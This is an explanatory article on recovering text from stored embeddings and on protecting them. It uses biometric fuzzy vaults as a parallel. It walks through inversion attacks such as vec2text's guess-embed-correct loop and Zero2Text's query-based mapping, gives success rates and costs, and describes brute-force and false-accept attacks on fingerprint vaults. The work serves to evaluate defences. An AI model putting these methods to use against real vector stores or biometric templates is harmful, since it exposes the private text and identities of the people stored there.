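# Making Text Embeddings Hard to Invert While Keeping Them Searchable

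## What inversion means and what a protected embedding has to do

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model, the encoder, computes from a piece of text. Developers train the encoder to give texts with similar meanings embeddings that lie close together, so a search for "car won't start" can find a page on flat batteries that shares no word with the query. Semantic search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that answer from a company's own documents all rely on embeddings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such chatbots usually work. The system cuts documents into chunks, the encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, and a vector database stores the results. When a question comes in, the encoder embeds it too, the database returns the chunks with the nearest embeddings, and a language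 model writes its answer from them.

Inversion is the recovery of a text, or something close to it, from its embedding. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts word for word from the embeddings of one commercial encoder. Many operators assume that stored embeddings are inherently private because people can't read them, and some organisations keep only the embeddings to satisfy a data-minimisation policy. Elaasar and Lopes point out that these organisations may still be keeping the text. A defence against inversion replaces each stored embedding with a protected one, which must prevent recovery of the text while still retrieving the right documents.

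Researchers in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint or iris, faced the same problem decades earlier. A biometric system stores a template, such as a set of fingerprint points or a face embedding, and compares it with a new reading that never matches exactly. Much of the vocabulary for judging text defences comes from biometrics.

### How embeddings rank documents

The thirteen encoders that Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, tested produce between 384 and 2,560 numbers per text. The commonest measure of closeness between two such lists is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when one draws both as arrows from the same origin:

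cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| · |d|)

Here q is the query's embedding, d is the document's, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a smaller angle. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the denominator 1 and leaves only the sum of products. The 1,024-number baseline in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this. Because the encoder processes queries and documents separately, an operator can embed the whole collection once, in advance, and then compute only one embedding per search. This makes search fast, but it also means the embeddings are stored where someone can steal them.

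Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per text. A doctor searches four notes for "trouble breathing at night", which the encoder maps to (0.6, 0.8). The doctor would consider two of the notes relevant.

| Rank | Note | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wakes up short of breath | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | yes |
| 2 | Sleeps badly, new baby at home | (0, 1) | 0.80 | no |
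| 3 | Asthma, inhaler renewed | (1, 0) | 0.60 | yes |
| 4 | Sprained ankle | (−1, 0) | −0.60 | no |

Recall@k is the share of all relevant items that appear among the first k results. Here recall@2 is one half and recall@3 is 1. Recall matters most for chatbots because the language model can use only what the search returns, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes.

Unlike recall, which ignores order within the first k results, nDCG@10 gives more weight to relevant results that rank higher. Each relevant result in the first ten adds its gain divided by log₂(rank + 1), and with yes-or-no relevance the gain is 1. The asthma note at rank 3 adds 1/log₂4 = 0.5 and the first note adds 1, for a total of 1.5. A perfect ranking, with the two relevant notes on top, would total 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92. If a defence disturbed the embeddings so that the asthma note slipped to rank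 4, nDCG@10 would fall to 0.88 and recall@3 would fall from 1 to 0.5.

Real scores are much lower. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Cirillo, Desiato and colleagues, 2026) compared six encoders on four parts of BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks, and the best averaged 0.638. We can therefore judge how much a defence lowers search quality only by comparing the same encoder's scores with and without it.

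### What an attacker may recover

The attacker may want the text itself, word for word or in close paraphrase. If a defence is in place, the attacker may settle for the original embedding, the list of numbers that the encoder produced before the defence changed it. Every tool for attacking unprotected embeddings works on that list. The attacker can run an inversion model on it, or can embed a collection of candidate texts (a reference corpus) and look for the nearest one. This search works even with a good deal of error, because the recovered embedding only has to be closer to the right candidate than to the wrong ones.

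An attacker may recover only an attribute, such as the topic of a message, the author's sex, or a diagnosis. Researchers usually measure this leak with a probe, a simple classifier trained on embeddings with known attributes. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) uses probes to predict patients' recorded race from representations of clinical text. The five groups are of equal size, so random guessing is right 20% of the time, and any accuracy above that counts as leakage. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the embeddings hide the attribute, since a stronger classifier may succeed on the same embeddings.

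An embedding can leak attributes of a text even when the full text can't be accurately reconstructed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that translates embeddings from one encoder's space into another's. The researchers inferred disease descriptions from translated embeddings of medical records, though their reconstructions of full texts were imperfect. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) treated inversion and attribute inference as separate attacks and trained an encoder to resist both. This reduced attribute inference by 80% but inversion by only 30%, so a good result against one attack is not evidence of protection against the other.

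### Five attackers

A thief who steals only the database has just the vectors. The company that hosts it has at least as much to work with. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026), a proposed defence for text embeddings, assumes a server that follows the rules but tries to read whatever it stores and processes. Such a server also sees which records each search touches, known as the access pattern, even when the query is encrypted. Raelijohn and colleagues compared six published inversion attacks and found that, besides the stolen vectors, all of them needed either access to the encoder or a set of leaked pairs. Translation methods such as vec2vec make this finding less reassuring because they need no pairs.

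An attacker who can also query the encoder can get the embedding of any text they choose. Any paying customer of a commercial encoder can do this. Elaasar and Lopes assume this kind of attacker, who cannot see the encoder's internals. If the store is unprotected, the attacker can use these queries to get as many training examples for an inversion model as they want to buy. If a secret key protects the store, the queries help much less, because the attacker can compute the original embedding of any text but not its protected form.

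A known pair is an original embedding or text together with its protected form. An attacker gets one whenever the store contains a public document they recognise or a message they wrote. The number of pairs needed to undo a keyed defence varies widely in the literature. A defence without a key gives no protection against attacks that use known pairs, because anyone who knows the method can make such pairs.

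Even an attacker who can only run searches, which seems the weakest position of the five, can identify the encoder and then query it directly. Raelijohn and colleagues gave this attacker a search system over public documents that returned three unordered results without scores. The attacker ran the same queries on copies of the system built with each candidate encoder and ruled out every candidate whose results differed. All 33 of the odd queries they wrote by hand, including strings of random letters, singled out the right encoder from thirteen. Of 7,433 ordinary generated questions, 1,249 did so on their own. The experiment assumes that the true encoder is among the candidates, which is reasonable when vendors publish the list of models they offer. Keeping the encoder's name secret is therefore a poor defence.

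The last attacker holds the secret key. This is the full disclosure case in the attacker models for biometric testing that Gomez-Barrero (2025) sets out in *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes a similar full-leakage attacker, who obtains everything the system stores permanently, including any helper data, the public information that lets a noisy new reading match the enrolled one. Password hashing has to protect passwords even in this case, but encryption stops protecting data once the attacker has the key.

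"Non-invertible" only has meaning relative to a specific attacker. Kurilenko audited an earlier design that shortens the embeddings, applies the same secret rotation to all of them, and encrypts the queries. The audit found that this design protects against someone who intercepts the network traffic, and partially protects against someone who steals the store and uses an off-the-shelf inversion model. It fails against an attacker with known pairs. If the attacker knows the rotation, the only remaining protection is the small loss from the shortening.

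### Three criteria from biometrics

The international standard for protecting biometric data, ISO/IEC 24745 (*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, second edition, 2022), contains three criteria that carry over to text.

*Irreversibility* means that the original cannot feasibly be recovered from the protected form. ISO's definition is stricter and rules out learning "any information" about the original data. Searchable text cannot meet that definition if the host can search it unaided, because the host learns at least which records resemble one another. Researchers therefore test whether the original can feasibly be recovered.

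*Unlinkability* means that nobody can tell that two protected forms come from the same original. For faces, the worry is that a bank and an employer could discover that they have enrolled the same person. For text, it is that someone could match protected copies of the same memo in two departments' databases, or in one database before and after a change of key.

*Renewability* means that an operator can withdraw a compromised protected form and issue a new one. Gomez-Barrero describes renewability as diversity over time, and unlinkability as diversity across systems at the same moment.

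ISO justifies renewability by noting that a person can change a stolen password but not a face, and can at most enrol another finger. Text has much the same problem, because a patient's diagnosis stays the same after a leak and the encoder gives the same note practically the same embedding every time. Switching to a new encoder protects future copies but not the stolen one. An operator can renew the transformation applied to the embedding, but this works only if the new version cannot be linked to the old one. Kurilenko tested SHARD for this and reported that it fails, because re-keyed records remained easy to match to their earlier versions.

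ISO (2018) issued a companion standard on testing, ISO/IEC 30136, which calls for measuring a scheme's accuracy, the probability of a successful attack and the information that leaks after a compromise. But when Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021) surveyed defences for face templates in *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*, they found that most claims of irreversibility and unlinkability rested on theoretical assumptions or a sentence of argument, with no attack run. Gomez-Barrero warns that neighbouring bits of a biometric template are correlated, so a calculation that treats them as independent overstates the attacker's work. The same problem can arise with text embeddings, because their numbers are not independent either.

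### Verification and retrieval

The analogy is limited because protected embeddings and protected biometric templates have to support different tasks. Biometric verification only checks whether a reading belongs to the person the user claims to be. The system compares the reading with the single template stored for that person and accepts it if the two are close enough. Measures of its errors include the false accept rate, the share of attempts with the wrong person's data that the system accepts. The system has no further use for how close the reading came, so a protection scheme may destroy that information.

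Many biometric schemes depend on this freedom. Ordinary cryptographic hashes, the standard protection for passwords, do not work directly for comparing faces, because two readings of a face always differ and the smallest change in the input scrambles the output. Schemes such as fuzzy commitment, which Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel describe, handle this with an error-correcting code. If the new reading lies within the code's tolerance, the system recovers a random codeword exactly and checks its hash; otherwise it recovers nothing useful.

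A retrieval query comes with no claimed identity, so the system has to compare it with the whole collection, or an index of it, and rank the results. The ranking has to be right among documents that are only moderately close to the query, as most relevant documents are. The query is a short question and its answer may be a long passage in different words, so they are not noisy readings of the same thing. This difference matters even without a defence. In Cirillo and colleagues' results, LaBSE, which was trained to match sentences with their translations, averaged 0.188 on the BEIR tasks, where the best encoder scored 0.638. Biometric identification lies between verification and retrieval, since it searches a database for an unnamed person but still looks for a single right answer.

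Separate secret keys are also harder to use in retrieval than in verification. A verification system can give each user their own key because the claimed identity shows which key to apply. In a search, the matching records aren't known in advance, so giving each record its own key multiplies the work on every query. SHARD gives each group of similar records its own key, so the client must transform the query separately for every group searched.

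## Recovering text from unprotected embeddings

*Information Leakage in Embedding Models* showed that attacks could recover between 50% and 70% of the input words from the embeddings of 2020 sentence encoders. Song and Raghunathan embedded texts of their own choosing, trained attack models to predict the words from the embeddings, and ran these models on the embeddings of other texts. They were testing the assumption that an embedding keeps the gist of a message but loses its wording. Early proposals for private language services relied on this assumption when they had the user's device compute an embedding and send only that to the provider.

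They did not recover the order of the words, so "the patient sued the doctor" and "the doctor sued the patient" would give the same result. Even so, the embeddings held more than the gist, and they could also be used to identify who had written a text. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, a classifier using one family of embeddings was 1.5 to 3 times as good at telling hundreds of authors apart as earlier methods of style analysis.

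The next step was to produce sentences. In 2023, Li, Xu and Song published the Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA), which trains a language model to write out the original sentence word by word, starting from the embedding. The attacker needs access to the encoder and text similar to the victim's, about 100,000 samples according to *ALGEN* (2025). The ALGEN attack needs only a few leaked samples because it aligns the victim's embeddings with the attacker's own.

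GEIA writes fluent sentences, but they often differ from the original text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested a decoder of this type on passages of 32 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work with. Each passage was about 25 English words long. The decoder scored 1.0 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share, and 47 on token F1, which compares the tokens and ignores their order. The older word-recovery method had a slightly higher token F1, 51. Neither method recovered any passage exactly.

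Fluent output also makes an attack harder to evaluate, because a language model can fill in likely words without the embedding. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025), a re-examination of GEIA, checks for this by masking some words of a sentence and comparing the probabilities the attack model assigns to them with and without the embedding. Only the difference can count as leakage from the embedding.

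### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris and colleagues treated inversion as a search problem. If e is the stolen embedding and φ the encoder, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

If the embedding of a guessed text has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target embedding, the attacker has almost certainly found the original text. Trying every text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ sequences of 32 tokens. Vec2text therefore starts from a reasonable guess and improves it.

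One language model, the inverter, writes a first guess from the stolen embedding alone. The attacker embeds this guess with the same encoder that produced the stolen embedding. A second model, the corrector, then writes a new version using the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding, and the difference between the two embeddings. The attacker embeds the new version and repeats the correction for up to 50 rounds. In the strongest setting, the attacker works on several candidate texts at once and after each round keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

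In one example from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, the sentence to be recovered introduces Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but gave the birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, with a cosine similarity to the target of 0.85. The second had the right year and profession, with a similarity of 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

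The loop works because anyone with access to the encoder can embed a guess and compare the result with the target, without knowing how to reverse the encoder. This comparison is very informative. When Morris and colleagues plotted reconstruction quality against cosine similarity, almost no reconstructions had an embedding close to the target and wording far from the original. They found no sign that different texts with nearly identical embeddings were a problem in practice. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) addresses the separate mathematical question of whether a language model can ever give two inputs the same internal representation.

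Similar texts have similar embeddings, which makes search possible but also helps an attacker. If changing a guess moves its embedding closer to the target, the new guess is probably closer to the original text. Adding noise to the stored vector or rounding its numbers weakens vec2text, because it then refines its guesses toward a slightly wrong target.

To test how much the feedback matters, Morris and colleagues trained a version of the corrector without giving it the embedding of its own latest guess. It could still edit the text, but it soon stopped improving. The starting point hardly mattered, since the full loop recovered 50.0% of the passages exactly when it started from random tokens, against 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

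Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word when it ran for 50 rounds and kept several candidates at a time, and 40.6% with a single candidate. The 92% figure, published in 2023, is the most quoted result on embedding inversion, and it comes from the most favourable of the paper's three main settings. The encoder was GTR-base, an open model that the researchers could run themselves, and the test passages came from the same source as the training passages. Against OpenAI's commercial encoder text-embedding-ada-002, the attack recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of those of about 81 tokens. Many of the failures at 81 tokens were near misses, since the average token F1 was still 84.

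The attack was cheap even in 2023. Embedding five million passages, the most the researchers trained on, cost about $35 through OpenAI's service. Training the slowest model took two days on four graphics processors.

Morris and colleagues also ran the attack on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, an American hospital database. They cut the notes to 32 tokens and used a version in which invented patient names replaced the removed ones. The attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names, while the inverter without correction recovered 11% of the names. The attack did worst on specific medical vocabulary such as "hypoxic". An attacker who wants to know who is in the database may therefore succeed even if most of the recovered notes contain errors.

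### What the reproduction confirmed

Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiments using the original team's released inversion models. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 92% originally, and 8.1% of the 81-token passages, compared with 8.0%. Because they did not train new models, their study confirms the measurements but doesn't show how easily someone else could train an equally good attack.

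Seputis and colleagues could not reproduce the 60.9% for OpenAI's encoder at 32 tokens, and got 4.8%. The original team had trained a separate model for that length but never released it, so Seputis and colleagues had to use the one trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. In further tests, both released models worked best at about the length they were trained for. Seputis and colleagues had no clear explanation for how badly the 128-token model did on short passages.

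Both teams also tested the attack on collections from BEIR. The table lists the BLEU scores by the average length of the texts. The inverter was trained on web passages from MS MARCO, so all rows but that one cover collections it had not been trained on.

| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, original study | BLEU, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M (news) | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
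| MS MARCO (web passages) | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-Fever (climate claims) | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 127.4 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| TREC-News (news) | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Recovery falls steeply in both columns as texts get longer. The effect of an unfamiliar subject is harder to isolate, but MS MARCO and Climate-Fever can be roughly compared because their average lengths are almost the same. The unfamiliar collection scored 15 points lower in the original study and only 3 points lower in the reproduction. Seputis and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between the columns to how the original experiments were run. Judging by the logs, Morris and colleagues seem to have used several versions of the model and tested as few as 90 texts from some collections.

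An embedding has a fixed length but must represent more words as the text grows, so recovery should become somewhat less accurate. The original study still measured a token F1 of 51.5 on 128-token news articles, but some of those matches will be words like "the" and "of" that appear in any English text. Many chatbot systems store passages of several hundred tokens, longer than anything in either study.

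Passwords are short, but they have little meaning for an encoder to capture. Seputis and colleagues embedded 1,000 passwords from each of three strength classes in a set leaked in 2015, then ran the released inversion models on them without retraining. The model for OpenAI's encoder recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The model for GTR-base recovered none. The attack therefore doesn't depend entirely on predictable prose, although predictability helps a great deal.

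### Newer commercial encoders

The encoders in the 2023 study are now old. Elaasar and Lopes have since tested the same attack on two commercial encoders that companies use today, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained a new inverter and corrector for each encoder on MS MARCO passages, which took roughly 770 GPU hours in total.

The test used 800 samples in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long so that differences in length would not distort the comparison. The general instructions came from a public collection of a million user prompts, and a keyword search of the same collection for words like "symptom" and "vaccine" found the health-related ones. A language model reworded each general instruction to make the third category. The other two categories were Wikipedia passages and short pieces of program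 code. The attack ran for at most five rounds with one candidate at a time. A reconstruction counted as exact if it matched the original apart from capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Exact matches (%) | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
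| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

OpenAI's embeddings yielded the most text in every category. They are also the longest, with 1,536 numbers against 768 for GTR-base and 1,024 for mistral-embed, but Elaasar and Lopes caution that the encoders differ in many other ways and that their experiment can't show which difference matters. They did not test shortened versions of the same embedding, which would have shown whether length matters.

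The health-related instructions were easiest to recover, perhaps because many of them follow a standard pattern, such as asking about the symptoms of a disease. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack without the embedding or with the wrong one, so we don't know how many of the 47.4% the decoder could have guessed from knowing how people phrase such questions. They warn against applying the figure to clinical notes, which look quite different.

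Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack once and give no confidence intervals, so small gaps between encoders may be chance. All the texts were in English. The inexact reconstructions were usually close in meaning to the original, with scores above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts. But this score can be high even if a name or dosage is wrong, and they did not measure how often the attacks recovered such details correctly.

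The difference between these results and the 92% from 2023 doesn't measure progress in privacy. Both studies used the GTR-base encoder, but the exact-match rate on Wikipedia text was 92% in the 2023 study and 9.0% in the other. The 2023 attack used a model trained on Wikipedia passages of exactly that length, ten times as many rounds and a wider search. Elaasar and Lopes note that more training or search could change their rates, and they do not claim to have found an upper limit. Their 47.4% is what a fairly modest attack achieves on short, formulaic prompts.

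### Attacks that need less

Training is the main obstacle to using vec2text. An attacker must collect up to five million texts, embed every one with the target encoder, and start again for each new encoder. Later attacks have removed these requirements one at a time, usually with some loss of accuracy.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), or TEIA, addresses the case where an attacker cannot query the encoder but has a small set of leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The attacker trains a substitute encoder on these pairs, then uses it to train a decoder. In a comparison that Raelijohn and colleagues cite, TEIA scored 22 out of 100 on ROUGE-L for short questions embedded by OpenAI's encoder, while GEIA scored 14. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. TEIA's results are much poorer when the leaked pairs don't resemble the target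 texts.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) introduced ZSInvert, an attack that needs no separate inverter for each encoder. A general-purpose language model proposes continuations of a text, and the attacker embeds them and keeps those closest to the stolen vector. The attack then paraphrases and corrects the resulting rough draft over several rounds, comparing each version with the stolen vector. The researchers trained the correction model only once and used it for every encoder.

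ZSInvert is less accurate than a well-trained vec2text. Its token F1 was between 50 and 60, while vec2text reached 99 on its best 32-token setting. In a test of ZSInvert on publicly released emails from the energy company Enron, the researchers counted 82% to 92% of the emails as leaking. With about half the words wrong, few of these can have been exact copies, so the rate reflects whether the attack recovered the content. They conclude that a breach of an embedding store should be treated as a breach of the documents. This seems right for a company whose emails discuss a merger, because the attacker would learn about the merger even if the exact wording was lost.

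*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no training or leaked pairs, only the stolen embedding and the ability to query the encoder. A small public language model writes candidate texts one token at a time. The attacker embeds all of them with a public encoder and sends only a selection to the target encoder. The attacker uses the returned embeddings to fit a linear map from the public encoder's space to the target's, then uses the map to predict the target embeddings of the remaining candidates. The map improves as the text grows, and because the attacker fits it afresh for each stolen embedding, the text's subject doesn't matter.

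The attack used an average of 2,180 queries per text. Most were only a few words long, so they totaled about 14,000 tokens, which would cost less than a fifth of a cent at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote. That is too little to deter attackers. The encoder's operator might notice one customer sending thousands of similar fragments of increasing length, but the victim whose stored embeddings leaked usually can't see that traffic.

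Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text on 200 web passages and 200 medical abstracts. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, it scored a ROUGE-L of 26.1 on the web passages and 24.6 on the abstracts, so the specialised subject made little difference. ALGEN, the strongest of the older attacks in their comparison, scored 14.8 and 13.9. When the attacker used a better public encoder, Zero2Text's score on the web passages rose to 29.2. One original text described BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, and the reconstruction named BACnet and correctly explained its purpose in different words.

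The comparison between Zero2Text and vec2text is unfair to vec2text, which was trained on only 1,000 pairs to match the budget of the other methods. With so little data, its corrector never learned to use the feedback, and its ROUGE-L was about 9. Zero2Text is therefore the better attack for someone with few resources. But the experiment doesn't show that Zero2Text beats a vec2text model trained on millions of pairs, and the 2023 results suggest that it wouldn't on short texts similar to vec2text's training data.

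Another attack, from *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026), needs training but makes no queries during the attack itself. It starts with every token in the sequence hidden. A neural network then fills in all positions in parallel and refines them over eight passes, guided by the stolen embedding each time. In principle, it can use the whole sentence to choose each word, whereas attacks that write from left to right can't go back to fix an early mistake.

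The attacker still has to embed about two million texts to train the network, and needs a new network for each encoder. After that the attack never contacts the encoder, so limiting queries or closing the attacker's account after a breach would come too late. On sequences of 32 tokens, Xiao reports that the network predicted 81.3% of the tokens correctly for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an open encoder from Alibaba, and between 75% and 79% in three other tests. The 81.3% comes from decoding the text left to right, so it doesn't measure the parallel method directly. Only 13.1% of the texts came out exactly right. Because the attack doesn't query the encoder, it lacks the exact check that made vec2text so precise.

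The attacks compare as follows. The last column can't serve as a ranking, because the researchers used different texts, encoders and measures.

| Attack | Year | What the attacker needs besides the stolen embedding | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word recovery (Song and Raghunathan) | 2020 | Access to the encoder, public text for training | 50–70% of the words, without their order |
| GEIA | 2023 | Access to the encoder, about 100,000 training samples similar to the target | Fluent sentences, rarely the original wording |
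| vec2text | 2023 | Access to the encoder for training and during the attack, up to 5 million pairs per encoder | 92% of 32-token passages exactly (GTR-base); 8.0% at 81 tokens (OpenAI) |
| TEIA | 2024 | A small set of leaked pairs, no access to the encoder | Fragments, ROUGE-L 22 on short questions |
| ZSInvert | 2025 | Access to the encoder during the attack, no training per encoder | Main content, token F1 of 50–60 |
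| Zero2Text | 2026 | About 2,180 queries per text, no training and no pairs | Main content in other words, ROUGE-L of about 26 |
| Masked diffusion | 2026 | Access to the encoder for training only, about 2 million texts | Up to 81.3% of tokens, 13.1% exact, at 32 tokens |

Few operators can block these attacks by keeping the encoder private, since most use a public model or a commercial service. Closing access to a commercial encoder may not help for long either. Raelijohn and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Tamber and colleagues trained small local models to imitate commercial encoders, using only the embeddings the services returned, and preserved most of the originals' search quality. An imitation good enough for search may still be too coarse for a loop like vec2text, which in its last rounds must distinguish sentences that differ by a comma.

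## Fuzzy vaults for fingerprints

A fingerprint template is usually a list of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Two scans of the same finger produce different lists, because some points go missing, false ones appear and the rest shift by a few pixels. The list also has no reliable order, which is a problem for fuzzy commitment because it compares two readings position by position. For this kind of data, Juels and Sudan (2002), in *A Fuzzy Vault Scheme*, proposed locking a secret with one set of items so that any other set that overlaps the first enough can unlock it.

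### How the vault works

At enrolment, the system turns the position of each minutia into a number x. It picks a random secret polynomial f of degree less than k and computes f(x) for every minutia. The resulting pairs (x, f(x)) are the genuine points. The system then adds many more random points, called chaff, that don't lie on f, and stores all the points in an order that doesn't reveal which are genuine. Fingerprint versions usually also store a hash of f or some other check value.

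To open the vault, the system takes a new scan and selects the stored points that lie close to the new minutiae. Exactly one polynomial of degree less than k passes through any k points with different x values, so k genuine points are enough to recover f by interpolation. If the selection includes some chaff, the system can try different groups of k points until the hash matches. Juels and Sudan used an error-correcting decoder for this step. Anyone who recovers f also recovers the fingerprint, because the genuine points are the ones that lie on f.

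With k = 2, the polynomial is a straight line, say f(x) = 3x + 5. A finger with minutiae at 2, 4 and 7 gives the genuine points (2, 11), (4, 17) and (7, 26). The system hides them among the chaff points (1, 20), (5, 9) and (9, 14). A new scan finds the minutiae at 2 and 4, misses the one at 7 and adds a false one at 9, so it selects (2, 11), (4, 17) and (9, 14). The line through the first two points passes the hash check, and the lines through the other two pairs fail it. An attacker without the finger has to choose from all six points, and only 3 of the 15 possible pairs give the right line. Real vaults use many more points and do the arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements.

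The vault's security depends on the difficulty of the polynomial reconstruction problem, which is to find a polynomial of low degree from many points when only a few of them lie on it. The best efficient decoder needs more than √(n(k − 1)) of the n points to be genuine. A typical fingerprint vault has 224 points, 24 of them genuine, and k = 9, so the decoder fails because it would need more than 42 genuine points.

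Juels and Sudan wanted a stronger guarantee, one that holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If a vault contains enough chaff, many other polynomials pass by chance through as many points as the real one does, and the attacker can't tell which is real. In the journal version, Juels and Sudan (2006) gave an example in which a secret is locked with 22 favourite films out of about 10,000, every other film is chaff, and k = 18. They expected about 2¹³⁹ such decoy polynomials and proved a security level of roughly 70 bits, meaning that an attacker faces about 2⁷⁰ equally good candidates.

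A finger image is too small to hold that much chaff. For the vault with 224 points, the same formula gives far fewer than one decoy. The real polynomial is then the only one that fits, and an attacker who finds it will recognise it. The proof therefore gives no protection here, and the vault's security depends entirely on how long the search takes.

### Guessing the points

The simplest attack is to pick k stored points at random, interpolate a polynomial through them and check the result. *The Fuzzy Vault for Fingerprints Is Vulnerable to Brute Force Attack* (Mihăilescu, 2007) showed that this takes far less computation than designers had assumed. A 2003 smart-card design was claimed to require 2⁶⁹ operations to break, but Mihăilescu estimated about 2⁵⁰. A later design that was easier to use required only about 2³⁶. Leaving out the hash would not have helped, because the attacker can check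 a guess by looking for further stored points on the same polynomial.

Better parameters could not fix this. Minutiae move between scans, so stored points must be at least about 10 pixels apart or the system will confuse them. With 10,000 points in one image, the average distance between neighboring points would be 2 to 5 pixels. Raising k makes guessing harder, but the rightful user then has to match more points, and poor scans often don't have enough.

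Tams (2013), in *Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint Based Biometric Cryptosystems*, rebuilt a published vault with 224 points, up to 24 of them genuine, and k = 9. If 24 are genuine, about one in 2.5 billion choices of 9 points contains only genuine points, so an attacker has an even chance of success after about 1.8 billion guesses. Each core of an ordinary 3.2 GHz desktop computer checked about 149,000 guesses per second, so four cores needed about 49 minutes to reach an even chance.

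### Guessing the finger

Random points are poor guesses because they ignore what fingerprints look like. In a false-accept attack, the attacker instead tries a collection of other people's fingerprints on the stolen vault, as if those people were logging in. Every biometric system sometimes accepts the wrong person, and one such error opens the vault.

If each wrong finger opens the vault with probability FAR, the false accept rate, then m wrong fingers all fail with probability (1 − FAR)ᵐ. The attacker has an even chance of success when this falls to one half, which happens at

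m = log(0.5) / log(1 − FAR)

Tams simulated 4,856 attempts with the wrong finger at k = 9, and 27 of them opened the vault. The false accept rate is 27/4,856, or 0.56%, so m is about 124. A failed attempt took 0.198 seconds on average, so the attack takes 124 × 0.198 ≈ 24.6 seconds on one core. On four cores it takes about 6 seconds, while brute force takes 49 minutes on the same machine.

The table gives the results for other values of k. Both attack times are for four cores, and the ranges for the false-accept attack reflect the statistical uncertainty in the false accept rate.

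| k | Genuine attempts accepted | False accepts in 4,856 attempts | Brute force | False-accept attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86.5% | 188 | 11.4 seconds | 0.31–0.41 seconds |
| 8 | 80.8% | 79 | 3 minutes | 1.2–1.9 seconds |
| 9 | 74.6% | 27 | 49 minutes | 4.2–9.3 seconds |
| 10 | 67.5% | 8 | 13.9 hours | 13–58 seconds |
| 11 | 58.9% | 5 | 10.2 days | 18 seconds to 2.1 minutes |
| 12 | 51.1% | 0 | 6.6 months | more than 54 seconds |

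At k = 12 the vault rejected every wrong finger, but it also rejected almost half of the genuine attempts. The lack of false accepts is weak evidence of security, because after 4,856 attempts without an error, the true false-accept rate could still be as high as 3/4,856, or 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At that rate an attacker would need about 1,100 fingerprints and less than a minute. The genuine acceptance rates are also optimistic, because Tams aligned the genuine scans using the unprotected originals, which a real system would not have.

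Tams argued that the false-accept attack is a threat even if few attackers own a large fingerprint collection, because such collections exist and a successful attack hints at equally fast statistical attacks that need no collection. A later paper by Tams, Mihăilescu and Munk, *Security Considerations in Minutiae-based Fuzzy Vaults*, put the security of a vault at essentially 1/FAR, whatever its brute-force figure. For one published vault with 440 points, Tams estimated that brute force would take about 20 years and the false-accept attack between 49 seconds and 2.5 minutes.

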